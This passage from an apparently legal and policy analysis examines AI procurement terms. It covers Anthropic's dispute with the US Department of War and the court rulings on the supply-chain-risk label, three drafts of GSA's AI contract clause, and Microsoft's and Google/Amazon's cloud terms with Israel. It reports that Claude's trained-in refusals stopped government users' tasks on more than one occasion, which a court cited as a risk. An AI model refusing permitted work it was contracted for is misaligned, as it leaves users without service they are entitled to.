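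The word "veto" exaggerates Anthropic's control, because the company could neither monitor the ban nor enforce it technically. A supplier that sells a limited licence always keeps some control over the remaining uses. A customer that dislikes the limits can buy from someone else, and Anthropic had offered to make that easier. The practical argument is stronger, because lawyers can disagree about "mass surveillance" for months, and an officer who fears breaching the contract may avoid uses that nobody meant to ban.

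Anthropic defended the surveillance ban by arguing that AI makes possible things that "existing law was not written to address". An agency can lawfully buy millions of location records, and a model can do much of the analysis that used to require many people. Anthropic also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. It defended the weapons ban by arguing that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that mistakes would have grave consequences.

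These reasons support different kinds of clauses. If the problem with autonomous weapons is reliability, the ban could end once a model passes tests both sides have agreed on. Better models don't solve the surveillance problem and may make it worse, because a more accurate system is better at tracking people. That ban could last until Congress regulates the purchase and analysis of Americans' data.

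The department could answer that Congress, not a contractor, should decide whether the law is out of date. It could also doubt that Anthropic's concern was only technical. Amodei wrote in January that the proposals came from an understanding of "how these particular models behave", but the company also said that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values". An official who reads both statements may suspect that Anthropic would keep the weapons ban even after the model passed every test. A clause with an expiry condition would have partly answered that suspicion.

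### Why two courts heard the case

Hegseth acted under two statutes that each let the department exclude suppliers who pose a "supply chain risk". Their definitions of that term are similar but differ in several words. Anthropic challenged the designation under one statute in the federal trial court in San Francisco. Challenges under the other statute go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

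| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Conduct | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| Did Anthropic fit the definition? | No | Yes |
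| Free speech claim | Anthropic won | Anthropic lost |
| Due process claim | Anthropic won | Anthropic lost |

An American company in a contract dispute fits more easily under "any person" than under "an adversary", and "manipulate" can describe conduct that is not hostile. The different wording may therefore explain why the courts disagreed about the statutes, but it can't explain their disagreement about the Constitution.

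### The California judgment

Michael had argued in his memo that Anthropic's restrictive terms "triggered" the statutory definition because they gave the company an operational veto. Lin rejected this. She read § 3252 as aimed at "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms", so in her view a supplier does not become a potential adversary by stubbornly insisting on a clause.

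The government's account of the danger also changed during the case. On March 17 Michael declared that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation. A week later, he discussed only the risk that a future version might contain hidden changes. Lin answered that the department tests each new model and decides whether to deploy it. She also found that Hegseth had violated the statute's procedures, because he never explained why milder measures would not work and because the risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, not the under secretary for intelligence.

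On free speech, the government said it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused the term quietly. Lin was not persuaded, because the department had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance while the bans were in force and did not threaten the designation until the dispute was public. The government also argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided the sanctions just by accepting the department's terms.

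Michael's memo partly supports each side on this point. He wrote that the risk increased when Anthropic insisted on terms that would "constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law", and increased again when the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press. But Hegseth's order that military contractors end all business with Anthropic is hard to explain as a response to a contract term, and the government conceded that no statute authorised it.

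Lin also held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting. Anthropic lost its separate claim that the president had exceeded his powers. The judgment does not require the department to buy Claude or accept the bans, and Lin noted that the department is free to choose its AI supplier. Axios reported that the government was expected to appeal.

### The D.C. Circuit's decision

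In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while the case was pending. It contrasted the financial harm to one company with "judicial management" of how the department obtains AI during an active military conflict, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25, it ruled two to one for the department.

In the majority opinion, which Judge Rao joined, Katsas held that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. He relied on the dispute over the overseas operation and on restrictions that Anthropic trains into the model, which had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion". The free speech claim failed because the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term it considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. The due process claim failed because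 the company received prompt notice and a fair opportunity to contest the decision afterwards. Section 4713 lets an agency delay notice in urgent national security cases.

Trained-in refusals are better evidence of an operational risk than contractual bans, because only a refusal by the model can immediately delay an officer. However, there was little evidence of refusals in the California case. That evidence concerned the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency that had been using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Lin found that government customers had otherwise given only positive feedback on Claude's performance.

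At the May hearing, Katsas also said that AI three months from now "will be totally different from the AI of today", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box". Both remarks describe a real difficulty, but it applies to every AI supplier. The government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque model.

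Judge Henderson dissented on whether Anthropic fell within the statute's definition of a supply chain risk. At the hearing, she had said she did not see "any evidence of maliciousness" and had called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

### The petition for rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing by the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or a bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required and that the court's decision conflicted with Lin's.

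The statutory argument is about how broadly to read "otherwise manipulate". In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's statements pointed to different threats. Because "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list, after "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", a court could limit it to similarly hostile acts. The department can reply that Congress put "maliciously" before only one of the verbs, and that a system can fail in combat whatever its maker intended.

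On November 20, the full court had not yet decided whether to take the case, but Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Unless the court does so again, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it under § 4713, even though Lin ruled against the other designation.

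### How much force the bans had

Neither side alleged that the department had broken the bans, so neither court had to decide what the bans covered or whether Anthropic could enforce them. The D.C. Circuit treated uncertainty about the bans' scope as part of the risk. Its decision allows the department to reject a supplier that insists on such terms, but does not invalidate them in a contract the department has signed.

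The best evidence that the bans restricted the department is how hard it worked to remove them. Michael's complaint that they constrained it "beyond what is in the law" would also help Anthropic in a later dispute over the old contract, because it shows that the department understood the bans to cover lawful uses. But Hegseth wanted the same permission from every supplier, so he may have been defending a principle rather than planning a particular use. Anthropic also could not monitor the department, so it had no way of knowing whether officers obeyed the bans.

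Anthropic estimated that the full set of sanctions it faced for insisting on the bans would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Other suppliers now have to consider that risk when the department asks them to drop a restriction. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns of growing uncertainty for contractors, though CCIA, a technology trade association, had backed Anthropic in court. A supplier whose model has no relevant built-in refusals could argue that its case is different, since Katsas did not rely on the contract terms alone.

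Such a supplier could also draft a ban that leaves the department in charge during an operation:

"Customer shall not use the system to choose and attack people unless a person approves each attack. During an operation, Customer decides whether a use complies, and Provider shall not suspend or alter the system. Provider may later have an auditor with the necessary clearance inspect the records, and may claim damages for any breach. Before each delivery, Provider shall list the tasks it has trained the system to refuse."

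Anthropic would have given up little by offering this, because it already could not suspend or alter a deployed model. It would also have gained an audit. The department would have known about trained-in refusals before relying on the model, and nobody would have had to call the company during a battle. Hegseth would still have had to make an exception to the January memorandum, because the clause forbids some attacks that the law allows.

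## Three versions of the US government's standard AI clause

The Pentagon negotiated individual words with OpenAI and Anthropic. Civilian agencies mostly buy software through standing contracts that the General Services Administration (GSA) has signed with vendors, so one GSA clause can settle the same questions for all of them. On March 6, 2026, a week after the Pentagon announced it would treat Anthropic as a supply chain risk, GSA released a first draft of such a clause, GSAR 552.239-7001. It gave agencies much the same freedom the Pentagon had demanded in its "any lawful use" memorandum. A second draft on June 17 limited that permission to the work each contract covers. The final text took effect on October 19 as a class deviation, which is binding policy that an agency issues before formal rulemaking.

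### How vendors' terms ranked before the clause

GSA's standard terms for commercial purchases already had an order-of-precedence clause, which ranks the documents in a contract. CGP (2015), a coalition of government contractors, reproduced the list. The schedule, which describes what the agency is buying, comes first, and software licence agreements come fourth. GSA (2018) confirmed that fourth place when it finished revising the terms.

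A vendor's acceptable-use policy usually enters the contract through its licence agreement, if it enters at all. Suppose the policy forbids screening job applicants. If the schedule specifies "a chatbot for screening job applicants", the schedule overrides the ban. If it specifies only "a chatbot", the two documents don't conflict, so the ban stands.

The 2018 revision also overrides some commercial terms directly. Under GSAR 552.212-4(w), a vendor that thinks an agency has broken its licence may not end the agency's access unless the contract allows it. The vendor must keep performing while it pursues a claim through the government's disputes process, and it can't materially change its terms after the award unless the agency signs a modification. A company that hosted its own model had therefore lost most of its power to close an agency's account or tighten its policy before anyone drafted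 an AI clause.

The ban itself remained, however, and the vendor could still claim damages for a breach. JD Supra's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* describes the March draft as a departure from GSA's efforts over about a decade to match commercial software terms.

### How the March draft cancelled policies without naming a use

The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), gave the government an irrevocable licence to use the AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. The draft also treated the whole clause as part of the schedule, which put it first in the contract's order of precedence. The clause overrode any conflicting policy or commercial agreement of the vendor or of another company that supplied the AI system.

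Neither provision mentions surveillance, weapons or any other specific use. But the licence permits every lawful use, so a vendor policy that forbids one conflicts with it, and the clause overrides the policy. The vendor keeps only its bans on illegal uses, because the licence does not permit those uses. Israel's government has reportedly obtained a similar override from its cloud providers.

The licence and the precedence rule depend on each other. Judges give specific terms more weight than general ones, so without the precedence rule a vendor could argue that its specific ban is an exception to the general permission. The rule, in turn, would have little effect without the broad licence, because most bans would not conflict with anything. The word "lawful" is the only limit left, and Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) pointed out that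 the draft neither defined a lawful government purpose nor explained what happens when the contractor and the agency disagree about one. The agency would probably go ahead, and the vendor would have to keep the service running while it argued.

A vendor could also try to enforce its policy through the software instead of the contract, but under the draft, the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of a vendor's "discretionary policies". The draft did not require the vendor to retrain the model or alter its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. According to Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026), these terms limit filters and other guardrails that act when the model answers a request.

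A vendor that blocked a use with a separate filter would have had to remove the filter for the government, while a vendor that had trained the model to refuse could have kept the refusals. Vendors that wanted to keep a ban therefore had a reason to train it into the weights, where an agency would find it hardest to inspect or remove. The D.C. Circuit later cited trained refusals of this kind as a reason to treat Claude as a risk.

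The March draft did leave one way to restore a ban. When an agency placed an order, it and the vendor could agree to revise several paragraphs, including the one containing the licence and the rule against refusals. A vendor whose product the agency badly wanted might have obtained an exception, but it would have had to ask for each one, whereas under the older terms its policy applied unless it conflicted with the contract.

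### From any lawful purpose to the work in the contract

Kramarczyk and Robbins report in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* that industry objected strongly to the unlimited licence. The June draft limited the licence to the contract's specific purpose and scope of work, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause*. PSC, an association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence (PSC, 2026).

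GSA kept a precedence rule in the June draft, which "establishes specific requirements that take precedence" over conflicting terms in the contractor's policies and commercial agreements. A vendor might argue that a general permission to use the system is not a "specific requirement", and so doesn't override the vendor's ban on certain uses. That argument is weak if the ban would stop the agency from doing the work it paid for. The narrower licence helps vendors much more than this argument does, because a ban on uses outside the contracted work no longer conflicts with the clause.

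The final version of the clause prevails over conflicting "terms of service, click-wrap, browse-wrap, or other commercial agreements", according to Wiley's summary in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Users accept click-wrap terms by clicking a button, while browse-wrap terms are written to bind anyone who uses a website. An official who clicks "I agree" on a chatbot's sign-in page therefore doesn't bring back a ban that the clause has displaced. The clause overrides only conflicting terms, so a vendor's other terms stay in place.

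The June draft's limit on the licence probably survived too. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, describes what GSA changed after that draft and mentions no change to the licence. Will would probably have noticed a return to "any lawful Government purpose".

### One ban under each version

Suppose a benefits agency buys a chatbot to summarise medical files and write letters to applicants. An official later wants the chatbot to read disability applicants' public social media posts for signs that they are fit to work. The vendor's policy, which is part of the contract, forbids using the chatbot "to monitor individuals' online activity". Assume that no law forbids the official's plan.

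Under the older terms, nothing in the schedule conflicts with the ban, so the agency may not read the posts. Under the March draft, it may, because reading the posts is a lawful government purpose, the licence overrides the policy, and the vendor has to remove any filter that blocks the request. But if the vendor had trained the model to refuse, the agency could have been permitted to use the model this way but unable to do so.

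Under the June draft, the agency again may not read the posts, this time because the licence covers only files and letters. The agency has no permission for anything else, whether or not the vendor's policy mentions it. This protects the vendor better than the older terms, under which it had to think of the use and ban it.

The result changes if the contract describes the work as "detecting fraud in disability claims". Reading the posts is then arguably within the June licence, and the clause overrides the ban. Under the older terms, the vendor could have argued that its policy was a specific limit on a general description of the work, but the June clause makes that argument much weaker.

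| | Work: medical files and letters | Work: detecting fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Older terms only | Forbidden by the policy | Unclear |
| March draft | Allowed | Allowed |
| June draft | Outside the licence | Probably allowed |
| Final clause, with the June licence | Outside the licence | Probably allowed |

The June limit therefore makes the description of the work the most important use restriction in the contract. An agency that writes "supporting the agency's mission" gets back nearly everything it lost when GSA dropped the March licence. A vendor that wants to keep a ban should put it in the same description, for example "detecting fraud in disability claims, not including review of social media". The exclusion then limits what the licence covers, so the precedence rule has no conflict to resolve. If the description is obviously unclear, the vendor needs to ask about it before bidding,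 which Korte failed to do over the chilled water pipes.

### When the seller does not own the model

Many government contractors sell products that run on another company's model. Suppose the vendor in the example is a reseller whose chatbot sends each request to a model developer's servers. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* describes a contractor that has a click-through agreement with its AI provider and can't negotiate the terms. The reseller's agreement with the developer also bans monitoring people's online activity.

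If the reseller had signed the March clause, it would have promised the agency every lawful use, including reading the posts. The clause was written to override the developer's terms as well as the reseller's own. But the developer never signed the government contract, so its agreement with the reseller would not have changed, and the reseller can't license rights it doesn't have. Once the agency started reading posts, the developer could close the reseller's account, and the reseller would break its promise to the agency because it could no longer supply the chatbot.

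The March draft put this risk on resellers by making them responsible for the developer's compliance. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* concluded that contractors would have to ensure that companies such as OpenAI, Google and Microsoft complied, or stop using their systems for the contract. A small reseller is unlikely to persuade these companies to change their terms.

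The older federal rule on commercial terms can make the reseller's position worse. If the developer adds a new ban during the contract, the agency doesn't have to accept it, because it is a material change. But the reseller is still bound by the ban if its agreement with the developer allows updates, so it must allow the agency a use that the developer prohibits. To protect itself, the reseller can ask the developer to keep the policy unchanged for the length of the government contract, though a developer with millions of other customers may refuse.

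Government contracts usually deal with such gaps through flowdown, which requires the main contractor to put certain terms into its contracts with suppliers. According to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026), the June draft required flowdown through the entire supply chain, including to developers outside the main contract. This solves the reseller's problem if the developer signs, because the developer accepts the same limits on its policy. If the developer refuses, the reseller has to find another model.

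Flowdown hardly works for open-weight models. Anyone can download them, so the developer may not know that the contractor exists, and it has nothing to gain by signing. PSC called these obligations unworkable, and Nvidia, which publishes open models, argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

GSA largely accepted this. The final clause defines a subcontractor as a company that handles government data in connection with the contract, and the flowdown duty applies only to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy or run the AI. If the reseller downloads a model and runs it on its own servers, the developer receives no government data and doesn't have to sign anything, though the model's public licence may still restrict the reseller. If requests go to the developer's servers, the developer handles government data, and the reseller still needs the developer's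 agreement.

The final clause also requires the main contractor to use "best efforts" in choosing and overseeing subcontractors and to report a material violation within 72 hours. Careful vetting can reveal that a developer's policy forbids the agency's work, but it can't make that work permitted. The narrower licence helps resellers more, because they can compare the policy with a single description of work before they bid. Under the March draft, they would have had to compare it with everything the government may lawfully do.

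### What else industry won and lost

Contractors also complained about how many products the clause would cover. In April, CGP (2026) asked GSA to exclude incidental uses of AI, such as features built into ordinary commercial tools. In August, CGP (2026) objected that the June draft applied whenever a large language model "processed" government data, which could include a contractor's internal tools. GSA agreed about internal tools, and the final clause generally applies only to AI that the government is buying. But it expressly covers document and productivity software in which a language model is a material feature.

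The March draft banned AI components from foreign companies. In June GSA replaced the ban with a preference for models from US companies, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The final clause exempts fully open models, whose developers publish their code and data as well as their weights, from flowdown of the requirements on foreign control, but the exemption doesn't cover open-weight models.

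Venable raised a more basic objection to the March draft. Under federal purchasing rules, an officer must get a waiver before adding terms inconsistent with normal commercial practice to a commercial contract. Software companies normally forbid some lawful uses, so a clause that cancels all such bans appears to depart from that practice. A licence limited to the contract's work is much easier to defend, since a commercial customer also expects to use a product for the purpose it was sold for.

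GSA also removed its ban on building "partisan or ideological judgments" into a model and most references to "unbiased AI principles", which come from a 2025 executive order. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and objectivity. Jessica Tillipman, the procurement lawyer who had criticised the wording of OpenAI's surveillance amendment, responded "Hallelujah" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Palantir had asked GSA to withdraw the entire rule.

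The government kept the right to test a model for bias, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that ideological content "could mean very different things to different people". The final clause also lets an agency suspend its use of a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor had fixed a performance problem. An agency that dislikes a vendor's ban can therefore stop using the product and wait for the vendor to offer an exception, without having to prove that the clause overrides the ban.

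## Cloud and AI terms in Israeli government contracts

Israel's government buys cloud computing and AI on two different sets of terms. Its defence ministry uses Microsoft's services under what the company calls a standard commercial relationship. Ministries also use Google's and Amazon's services under Project Nimbus, a 2021 contract whose terms Israel largely set. Microsoft's and Google's standard terms forbid customers to violate other people's rights. In September 2025 Microsoft cited its terms when it cut off some services to an Israeli military unit, but Google and Amazon may have agreed to give up the right to do the same.

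### How Microsoft learned about the phone calls

On August 6, 2025, The Guardian reported that the unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls that it had obtained through mass surveillance in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft had already investigated the ministry's use of its products that year, interviewing dozens of employees, reading internal documents and hiring an outside firm. In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence of a breach. It warned that it could not see what customers did on their own servers or on other companies' clouds. That limit does not explain why it missed the recordings, which were in a Microsoft data centre in the Netherlands.

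A better explanation is that Microsoft had promised not to look at its customers' files. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote to employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that a second review had examined only the company's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents and messages, and not the ministry's files. The records showed that the ministry was using storage in the Netherlands and AI services, which supported parts of The Guardian's report. Smith thanked the newspaper, whose sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

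Storage records look much the same whether the files contain phone calls or payrolls, so Microsoft could learn little from them until someone outside the company described the contents. Unlike Anthropic at the Pentagon, Microsoft ran the servers itself, but its privacy promise left it nearly as dependent on outsiders to discover a breach. In a shareholder proposal, IPJC (2026) criticised Microsoft for failing to find the misuse through its own human rights checks before a newspaper did.

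### The terms behind the suspension

Smith wrote that Microsoft's terms of service prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, but did not name a clause. In other statements, the company referred to two documents, an acceptable-use policy for all online services and a code of conduct for AI services. Neither contains the phrase "mass surveillance".

The acceptable-use policy in Microsoft's *For Online Services* bans any use that the law prohibits and any use "to violate the rights of others". The second ban is more useful here, because Israel could argue that its own law allowed the interception. But the policy does not specify which rights count or which country's law defines them. Microsoft could argue that the ministry knew how the company understood the words, since Smith wrote that Microsoft had insisted on its principle against mass surveillance for more than two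 decades. Public statements are weaker evidence of the ministry's knowledge than a letter to the ministry would have been.

The AI code is more specific. Microsoft's April 2025 version bans "unlawful" surveillance of a person, and separately bans "ongoing surveillance" or "persistent tracking" of a person without their valid consent. The second ban has no exception for lawful surveillance, so a military order would not replace consent. However, the code covers only AI services, so it could apply to software that transcribed or searched the calls, but probably not to the storage.

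Microsoft's description of these documents changed after the newspaper report. In May 2025 it said they prohibited uses that harm people or affect them unlawfully. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, repeats most of that wording but gives "the mass surveillance of civilian populations" as its example of a forbidden use. A broad ban lets a provider cite a specific example like this later, even if nobody had stored phone calls in mind when writing the ban.

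The terms also limit how Microsoft may respond. Microsoft may restrict access to AI services when it has "a reasonable basis to believe" that a customer is violating the policy or the code. The general clause, which covers storage, allows suspension for "violations", so a court might require Microsoft to prove that one had occurred, which would be difficult with billing records and a newspaper article. Under the code, customers "deemed by Microsoft" to have violated its terms may also lose access at the company's "sole discretion", but the ministry could answer that a code for AI services does not govern storage.

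The ministry's signed agreement is not public and may include special terms. If the standard terms apply, they gave Microsoft a considerable practical advantage. To win a lawsuit, Microsoft would have had to prove a breach without reading the files. Instead, it suspended the service, which left the ministry to decide whether to sue. Microsoft also invited the ministry, which knew what was in the files, to show that its use had complied with the terms.

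### What stayed in service

Microsoft disabled "specified" subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services. It continued to protect Israel's networks against cyberattacks, and according to its June 2026 summary, it still provides the ministry with products and services including software, professional services, Azure and AI translation. *Microsoft block israeli military cloud ai services palestine protests*, TechYes' copy of a report by The Verge, quotes a staff campaign group's complaint that the "vast majority" of the military contract remained.

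The wording of the acceptable-use policy may partly explain this. Microsoft may suspend a service "only to the extent reasonably necessary", and evidence about one unit's storage would hardly justify cutting off another unit's email. To end the whole relationship, Microsoft would have needed a different right, such as a right not to renew.

The suspension also came too late to stop Unit 8200 from keeping the recordings. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*, which summarises The Guardian's reporting, the unit appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, while Microsoft acted seven weeks after publication. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to move the recordings to Amazon's cloud. Amazon and the Israeli military did not respond to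 the newspaper's request for comment.

A suspension can also have side effects. *EVIDENCE AT RISK* (The Yeshiva World, October 2026) reported that Microsoft's restrictions were complicating the US prosecution of a man accused of taking part in the October 7 attacks. The defendant had asked the court to halt the authentication of six recordings that prosecutors were using as evidence. A clause that stops new uploads and analysis but lets the customer export existing files under supervision could reduce this problem, although here it would also have let the unit keep its archive.

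### What is known about the Nimbus terms

Israel chose Amazon and Google over Microsoft, Oracle and IBM in April 2021 for a cloud project worth more than $1 billion, according to Reuters' *Israel picks Amazon's AWS, Google for flagship cloud project* (2021). The military was to be one of the project's customers. The full contract is not public, so most accounts rely on leaks and a small amount of official text.

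The official text is a 63-page overview on the Israeli government's procurement website. The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) quotes its most important sentence: "The Adjusted Terms of Service are the only terms that shall apply". Israel "adjusted" the suppliers' own service agreements to produce these terms, which its Finance Ministry calls confidential. Under the overview, the government may also make "any use of any service" in a supplier's catalogue.

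The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink* republished an investigation by +972 Magazine, Local Call and The Guardian, which drew on leaked Finance Ministry documents, including a final version of the contract. The journalists report that the contract prohibits Google and Amazon from restricting how Israel uses their products, even if the use breaches their terms of service. That would presumably rule out a suspension like Microsoft's.

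| Document | Status | Reported content |
|---|---|---|
| Contract overview | Published by Israel | Only the adjusted terms apply; the government may make any use of listed services |
| Document on the "Digital Marketplace" for other companies' software | Quoted by The Intercept | No restrictions, "including 'permitted use' rules" |
| Adjusted terms of service | Confidential | Unknown |
| Google lawyer's email, December 2020 | Leaked, written before the award | Israel can change the contract alone; Google has "almost no ability to sue" over breaches of the permitted uses |
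| Finance Ministry papers and final contract | Leaked, described by journalists | The companies may not restrict use, even if it breaches their terms |

The published text alone casts doubt on whether the companies' ordinary policies apply. The US government's standard AI clause leaves a vendor's non-conflicting terms in place, but the word "only" in the Nimbus overview excludes all of the provider's standard terms, including any that would let it suspend the service.

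The companies may still be able to suspend service for some reasons, such as unpaid bills or a cyberattack, because the published text does not rule out a suspension clause in the adjusted terms. The evidence that they cannot suspend service over a forbidden use comes from the leaks. The lawyer's email is weaker evidence of this than the final contract, because it describes the terms Google expected if it won.

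### The companies' replies

Google has repeatedly said its policies apply to Nimbus. A spokesperson told Wired in 2024 that the Israeli ministries using Nimbus "agree to comply with our Terms of Service and Acceptable Use Policy", and linked to the public versions of both. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, told employees something similar that October. When The Intercept asked about the adjusted terms, another spokesperson said nothing had changed and declined to discuss the wording.

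Google's statement and the documents could both be accurate. Israel started from the suppliers' own agreements, so the adjusted terms may repeat Google's ban on violating "the legal rights of others" while removing the means to enforce it. The ministries would then have agreed to comply, but Google could do little if they broke the ban. This reading is hard to reconcile with the permission for "any use", though. If the lawyer's email is right that Israel can change the contract on its own, Israel could also delete whatever remains of the ban. With Israel's agreement, Google could settle the matter by publishing the clause that makes its policy part of the contract.

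Google also says the work is "not directed at" sensitive or military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence services, which describes the project's purpose but does not forbid anything. In Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel's leading arms makers required to use Google, Amazon cloud services*, a Google spokesperson adds that the company will not design or deploy AI for mass surveillance. This promise covers Google's own conduct, so a customer that built a surveillance system from ordinary storage and translation tools would not break it.

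Amazon has said much less. It neither confirmed nor denied the reported terms to Engadget, saying that it respects its customers' privacy and does not discuss its relationship with them without their consent (*Google and Amazon's Israeli cloud contracts*).

### If the recordings moved to Amazon

Unit 8200 reportedly planned to move its archive to Amazon. If it did so and a journalist told Amazon what the files contained, that would test the difference between the two arrangements.

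If the unit had opened an ordinary account, Amazon's standard terms would apply, and Amazon could consider suspension much as Microsoft did. If the unit used Nimbus, and the leaked account is accurate, Amazon would have no right to act on the same evidence. Amazon runs the servers, so it could still disable the service, but it would break the contract and could owe damages. Since the Nimbus data centres are in Israel, an Israeli court might also order Amazon to restore access.

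A negotiated contract can therefore keep a ban but make it almost unenforceable. Microsoft's ban was vague and did not mention the conduct it was used against, but the company could act on it without first winning a lawsuit. A provider that must make concessions may do better to accept a narrower ban and keep the right to suspend service than to keep a broad policy it cannot enforce.

### Other explanations for the difference

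Publicity mattered, since Microsoft acted only after The Guardian's report, but it was not always enough. Journalists had also reported that the military kept surveillance data on Amazon's cloud. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft fuel Israeli military aggression in Israel's war on Gaza* quotes sources who described an "infinite store" of information there, which the army sometimes used before airstrikes. Yet in September 2025 the Microsoft campaigners described their company as the first US technology firm to stop selling some technology to the Israeli military, which suggests that Amazon had not suspended anything. The New Arab's *Microsoft cuts Israeli access products over Gaza surveillance* notes that the Associated Press published an investigation in February 2025, and Microsoft's review that spring ended without a suspension. The August allegations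 were more precise, so the company could check them against its records.

Staff pressure may have affected the timing. Microsoft employees had held a sit-in in Smith's office less than a month before the decision, and the company had fired some protesters. Google employees had also protested against Nimbus for years without obtaining a suspension. This is consistent with the view that the contract prevented a suspension, but also with the simpler explanation that Google's managers did not want one.

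The commercial explanation is the hardest to separate from the contractual one. Microsoft gave up a few subscriptions and kept the rest of its business with the ministry, while Google and Amazon would have risked a contract worth more than $1 billion. The size of the contract also helped Israel get its terms. Google's lawyer warned executives that the company would have to accept a "non negotiable" contract if it won. Engadget, citing The Guardian, reports that Microsoft lost the Nimbus bid partly because it refused some of Israel's terms. Microsoft may therefore have been more determined to keep control from the start. If so, the companies already differed before the contracts added to that difference.

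Two cases are too few to determine how much each factor contributed, but they show that a right to suspend is not enough by itself, because Microsoft apparently had the same right in May 2025 and did not use it. The right made it easier and legally safer for the company to act once it had evidence and a reason to act.

### Developments in 2026

Microsoft ended its inquiry in June 2026 without changing its factual findings. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* criticised the company for never examining the contents of the military data. The Guardian's *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) reported that Microsoft had promised closer review of national security contracts before signing, periodic reviews of its acceptable-use policies, and better guidance for employees. Microsoft is also reviewing how it oversees staff who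 hold foreign security clearances, and it had already opened a channel for employees to report suspected misuse anonymously. The channel could help Microsoft learn of a breach before the press reports it, but none of the measures lets the company inspect what a customer stores.

The wording has changed less. A version of Microsoft's *For Online Services* from August 2026 bans scraping and reverse engineering in its acceptable-use policy but still does not mention mass surveillance. Unlike the earlier version, it states that Microsoft may run automated classifiers to detect violations in its AI services. No similar sentence covers ordinary storage, where the unit kept its recordings. A new express ban would not immediately bind every customer, because the general terms stay fixed for the length of a subscription. Customers must, however, follow the most current version of the AI code.

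A complaint filed on December 7, 2026, concerns services that Microsoft did not disable. Rights groups asked the Dutch data protection authority to investigate Microsoft's role in Al Munasseq, an app that Palestinians must use to request Israeli permits to work, seek medical care or visit family. The groups allege that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands handle the app's monitoring, security and authentication, according to Anadolu Agency's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app*. The same day, Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026) announced a coalition's second warning to the company about its contracts with Israel.

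If the app tracks its users with Microsoft's AI services, the code's ban on persistent tracking without "valid consent" could apply. Israel could answer that users consent when they install the app, and the groups could reply that consent is not valid when someone needs the app to get to work or to a hospital. If the app uses only ordinary cloud services, Microsoft would have to decide whether the app "violates the rights of others". Unlike the phone recordings, the app is not secret, so Microsoft can judge much of what it does without opening the ministry's files.

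## Responsible AI licences and the Llama licence

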